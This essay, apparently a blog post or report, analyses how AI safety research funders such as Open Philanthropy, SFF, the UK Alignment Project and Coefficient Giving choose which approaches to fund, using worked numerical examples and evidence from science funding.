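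Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and marked others with a dagger, which meant that proposals had to meet a high bar.

| Group of areas | Starred | Unmarked | High bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking and defending models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 |

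Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three areas: conceptual work on the risks, entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence, and new kinds of model that are easier to understand. A funder would want such work most if current approaches failed, which Open Philanthropy considered an important possibility for superintelligent systems. The high bar may still have been right, because ambitious conceptual proposals are hard to judge and many are probably weak.

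However, a higher bar can exclude nearly every proposal in an area. Suppose reviewers' scores average 60 in every area, with a standard deviation of 12. If the funder accepts starred proposals at 60, unmarked ones at 70 and dagger ones at 80, it funds half of the first group, a fifth of the second and a twentieth of the third. The marks also affect who applies. Open Philanthropy advised people choosing between areas to avoid the dagger topics, so a small number of applications could mean either that few researchers had good ideas there or that many had followed its advice.

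Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. It gave priority to work in the listed areas but was willing to fund other work.

The eligibility rules also favoured particular methods within each area. In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) starred the search for better ways to stop models from misbehaving in the worst cases. To qualify, a method had to improve a single model, and systems in which a second model monitors the first belonged under another heading. In interpretability, the funder encouraged variety by asking for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied way of finding a model's internal features.

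The foundation Schmidt Sciences is less strict about its list of questions. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), it welcomes proposals that match none of them, provided they clearly serve the aim of one of the document's sections. But it says that most work on supervising superhuman systems has been theoretical and that it wants to encourage experiments, so a theorist in that area probably starts at a disadvantage.

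### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to attract researchers from many disciplines. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the work would help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

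About one application in eight reached the shortlist, but three in five shortlisted proposals succeeded. Most of the selection therefore happened before the in-depth expert review, so bias among the people who drew up the shortlist would have mattered more than bias among the later reviewers. The criteria can also favour some approaches. "Actionability", for example, presumably favours a method that developers could use next year over a proof about idealised agents.

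The institute highlighted three very different projects. The nonprofit LawZero is building Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. If one of these ideas fails, the others could still work. But the institute chose these three to show the programme's range, so the other 57 may be more alike.

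The fund's £27 million comes from governments, foundations and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. If all of it went to the first 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average. OpenAI says grantees may also get access to compute and expert support, which could help mathematicians who have never run a large experiment.

### Combining recommenders' valuations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure called the S-Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes roughly these steps:

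1. For each applicant, every recommender specifies how valuable the first dollar would be and how the value falls as the applicant gets more.
2. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, it assigns money to the applicant that the recommender values most at that point.
3. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss, then revise their valuations.
4. The donor specifies in a similar way how much to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final grants.

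Taking turns gives very different results from averaging. Suppose three recommenders can each direct $1 million. A theory group can use $1 million, while an interpretability group and an evaluation group can each use $2 million. All three recommenders value a dollar for interpretability at 6 points and a dollar for evaluations at 5. One recommender values a dollar for theory at 10 points, and the other two value it at 0.

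| Method | Theory | Interpretability | Evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average the valuations | $0 | $2 million | $1 million |
| Take turns | $1 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Take turns, with another $1 million directed by the average valuation | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |

When recommenders take turns, an unusual approach needs only one enthusiast to get funding. The evaluation group loses out because it is nobody's first choice, although everybody likes it. The last row shows how a simulated recommender that uses the average valuation can help such a group. SFF included one in 2025, called the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

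The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows both effects. The round had a main track and two smaller ones, for recommenders concerned with freedom (preventing concentrations of power) and fairness (helping disempowered people). MIRI, known for its mathematical work on alignment, received a recommendation of $1,607,000, with $1,561,000 from the three Freedom recommenders and $46,000 from the six Main recommenders. The research group FAR.AI received a recommendation of $919,000, 74 percent of it from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

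SFF recommenders can't veto a grant they object to, but they can publicly disown it, and SFF puts an asterisk beside the grant for each one who does. In 2025, the company Ovelle Bio got $667,000 with two asterisks. The lack of a veto protects unpopular approaches, but it also means that SFF can fund a harmful project even when recommenders correctly object to it.

The donor's own preferences enter when he decides whom to trust.

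| Recommenders | Planned | Recommended | Average per recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $3.58 million | – |

On average, a Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness recommender, although the two tracks had the same planned budget. Tallinn's decisions about whom to defer to presumably explain much of the difference. Recommenders could support any eligible application, so the tracks' names don't reliably indicate what they funded.

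SFF also boosted applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give too. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million took this form. Matching reduces dependence on Tallinn, but it favours groups that already appeal to other donors. MIRI, for example, could collect $1,392,000 of its recommended funding only by raising money elsewhere.

A new platform has opened the S-Process to more donors. Its first round should distribute about $20 million and is open to anybody giving away at least $100,000 this year, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Donors can choose which evaluators to follow or bring their own. Donors who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $500,000 project, donors giving away $6 million, $3 million and $1 million would pay $300,000, $150,000 and $50,000.

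According to *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This fee pays for scarce work, but it also rewards evaluators for holding views that rich donors share.

### Letting one person decide

In *regranting*, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets each make grants without anyone else's agreement. On Manifund, an open platform that uses regranting, AI safety projects received about 234 grants totaling $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. Money can arrive within days, whereas a full SFF round takes six to eight months.

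Suppose only one in ten qualified people thinks an unusual approach is worth funding. If a panel of five decides by majority, the approach has less than a 1 percent chance of getting money. If the applicant can go to five regrantors in turn, the chance that at least one says yes is 41 percent. But a bad project that one person in ten mistakes for a good one has the same 41 percent chance. The calculation assumes that the regrantors think independently. If they all learned the field in the same place and agree on everything, asking five gives the same 10 percent chance as asking one.

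Funding therefore comes to favor some approaches mostly through the choice of regrantors. Whom the regrantors know also matters, since an applicant has to get their attention. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* carries a similar risk because it looks for founders partly through talent scouts and bounties for successful referrals, though Coefficient still makes the final decision.

Individuals also control which applications reach SFF's panels. Tallinn or an SFF adviser appoints "speculators", who can approve an early grant to an applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received an early grant. Speculators consider Tallinn's published priorities and use their own judgement, so an approach that none of them likes will rarely reach the recommenders. A comment on *Lightcone Commons* announces a plan to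 drop the early-grant requirement on the new platform.

A funder can also reward regrantors for good decisions. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, from 2023, offered urgent applicants a decision by a single evaluator. The organisers would later judge how much value each grant had produced and raise or lower that evaluator's budget. This is sensible if they wait long enough, but if they judge after six months, an evaluator who funds quick experiments will probably gain budget at the expense of one who funds theory.

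### The $160 million bet on Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that began in June 2026. Resolution aims to combine alignment theory with careful experiments, using AI systems to do part of the research. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire fund, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation.

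Coefficient Giving says it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. It also thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which would leave little time for an organisation to grow through a series of small grants. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the nonprofit Resolution gives further reasons. It says that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check whether a result is true than researchers who only try to raise a test score. Resolution also believes it needs a critical mass of excellent researchers working closely together, with plenty of compute, to keep up with the AI companies.

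If research needs a critical mass, dividing the money could waste it. There were also too few shortlisted proposals to use $160 million in small grants. At an average of £450,000 (about $600,000) each, that sum would pay for more than 260 additional Alignment Project grants, but only 41 shortlisted proposals went unfunded, and funding them all would have cost about $25 million. The rest would have had to go to proposals that the institute had rejected at the first stage or to researchers who had not applied.

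The bet is also less concentrated than it looks. It is about 16 percent of the billion dollars Coefficient expects to commit this year, and Resolution plans to work on several research areas and pass some of the money to outside alignment researchers. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* carried an advertisement for a chief operating officer to help divide capital among "a portfolio of research bets". Irving and his colleagues now make the choices between research bets that a funder would otherwise have made by selecting among separate organisations.

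Those research bets could still fail together, because they all depend on the same leadership and probably on AI systems becoming good enough at theory in time to matter. By August, Resolution had merged with Timaeus, an interpretability group that had raised money from SFF. The merger may help both teams, but it leaves the field with one fewer organisation making independent decisions. Resolution also pays well above nonprofit norms, so it may recruit senior researchers from other safety groups, in which case the field would gain less than Resolution does.

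The grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on whether Resolution hires successfully and needs the compute. That protects Coefficient from paying for staff and chips that Resolution can't use. But an organisation can hire 50 good people and keep its GPUs busy while its central idea is failing. A further condition could require outside reviewers to check, after a year, whether AI-assisted theory had produced results that other researchers could use.

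FAR.AI is growing with money from several sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal funders, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, and argues that this variety protects FAR.AI's independence. But having several funders is little protection if the largest could stop the work by leaving, and the amounts may be very unequal. SFF's recommendation of $919,000, most of it a matching pledge, is only about 3 percent of $30 million.

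### Paying for inputs that several approaches share

A funder that doesn't want to choose between research approaches can pay for inputs that many approaches use, such as a pool of compute, a research manager or software for running experiments. These inputs stay useful when priorities change. If interpretability becomes less promising, oversight researchers can use the same chips, and a manager can move to another team far more easily than a scientist can change fields.

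Some funders help with compute and infrastructure. The Alignment Project offers compute alongside its grants, Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, and Resolution will spend part of its regranting money on infrastructure that it shares with other groups. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected to decide faster on some requests for research expenses such as cloud computing and access to commercial models.

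Equal amounts of a shared input don't help every approach equally. Suppose a funder gives ten groups $100,000 each in GPU credit. Five interpretability groups use all of theirs. Three evaluation groups use only $20,000 each because they need tokens from closed models, and two theory groups use $5,000 each. The gift is worth $500,000 to interpretability and $10,000 to theory.

Cash would be more neutral, but buying in bulk can be cheaper. With a 20 percent discount, $1 million buys compute that would normally cost $1.25 million. The funder does better than with cash only if the groups use more than 80 percent of that compute, and in the example they use 57 percent. The funder could let groups exchange unused credit for tokens or a research manager's time, which would reduce both the waste and the advantage to interpretability.

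Research managers are useful to teams with several junior staff but do little for a theorist who works alone. Access to a company's model helps the groups that study that model, and the company decides what they may do with it. A funder could negotiate one agreement for 20 groups so that each doesn't have to ask separately. But if the agreement only let groups send questions to the model, it would exclude most interpretability research.

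Unlike with the other inputs, one group can use software without leaving less for others. In its guide to the 2025 areas, Open Philanthropy showed particular interest in new harmful-task tests built with Inspect, a shared framework for evaluating models. Such a tool saves evaluation teams from each writing the same code and makes their results easier to compare. It can also influence which research people do, because it makes evaluations easier relative to work it doesn't support. And if 30 teams rely on a scoring program with a hidden fault, 30 results may be wrong for the same reason.

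A funder should ask which groups would use a shared input and how much each would gain from it, then spend some money separately on the groups that would gain little.

### Evidence from science funding

Economists have studied these choices in established sciences. In the best-known comparison, *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso followed 73 life scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in the mid-1990s and compared them with 393 early-career prize winners who relied on project grants from the US National Institutes of Health. At the time, HHMI appointed people for five-year terms, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. The project grants had shorter review cycles and more closely defined goals.

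The three economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time. HHMI support was associated with 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more among the most cited 1 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. These results fit the idea that patient funding encourages people to take risks. But HHMI did not choose people at random, and its appointments bring money and prestige as well as time, so patience may explain only part of the difference.

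Research on grant size mostly favours spreading money. In *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found supported wider dispersal, and many of the empirical studies found that returns level off or fall as grants get larger. For example, in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) found that Canadian researchers with larger grants had less scientific impact per dollar, and that researchers whose funding increased didn't predictably have more impact afterwards.

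In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2017), Goldstein and Kearney studied the US energy research agency ARPA-E, which lets individual programme directors overrule reviewers' average scores. The directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of them, and this led the agency to fund more uncertain and creative ideas. SFF's turn-taking algorithm should have a similar effect. However, the study describes what the directors chose, and more creative projects aren't necessarily more successful.

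AI safety funders should apply these findings cautiously. HHMI chose from a large supply of scientists with long records, whereas many people in AI safety have only a few years of work to be judged on. A five-year appointment that began in October 2021 would have started before the release of ChatGPT and ended this month. That is a strong argument against committing five years of funding to a fixed project, but a weaker one against supporting a capable person who can change projects. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a method will keep an AI system under control.

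The evidence on grant size has little bearing on Resolution, because most of it concerns individual scientists and small teams, often with grants thousands of times smaller. It can't show whether a new organisation needs $160 million to reach a critical mass. It is more relevant to ordinary grants, where it gives funders some reason to support a second researcher, if somebody can supervise them, rather than double an established researcher's budget.

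No AI safety funder seems to have published a comparison of research results under different procedures for selecting grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports what happened to the grants of a small general funder, which is more than many funders do, but it doesn't compare procedures. It also shows that outcomes can be hard to score. One grant supported a campaign for a new voting method in Seattle. The proposal failed, but a rival reform that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed.

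SFF's figures allow a rough comparison between the speculators' judgements and the full procedure's, but not between their results. In 2025, speculators had already given about $7.7 million to organisations that the full procedure later recommended. Only $0.59 million of this, across seven organisations, exceeded the later recommendations. This suggests that individuals deciding quickly seldom gave much more than the panel would have. But the figures leave out organisations that received an early grant and no later recommendation, where the two disagreed most.

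A funder could learn more by randomly assigning borderline applications to a panel or a single regrantor, then asking reviewers two years later which projects had produced something other researchers used. If 30 percent of the panel's projects and 50 percent of the regrantor's met that standard, the funder would need about 93 funded projects from each to detect the difference reliably. SFF made roughly 90 recommendations in its 2025 round, so several funders would have to run the trial together.
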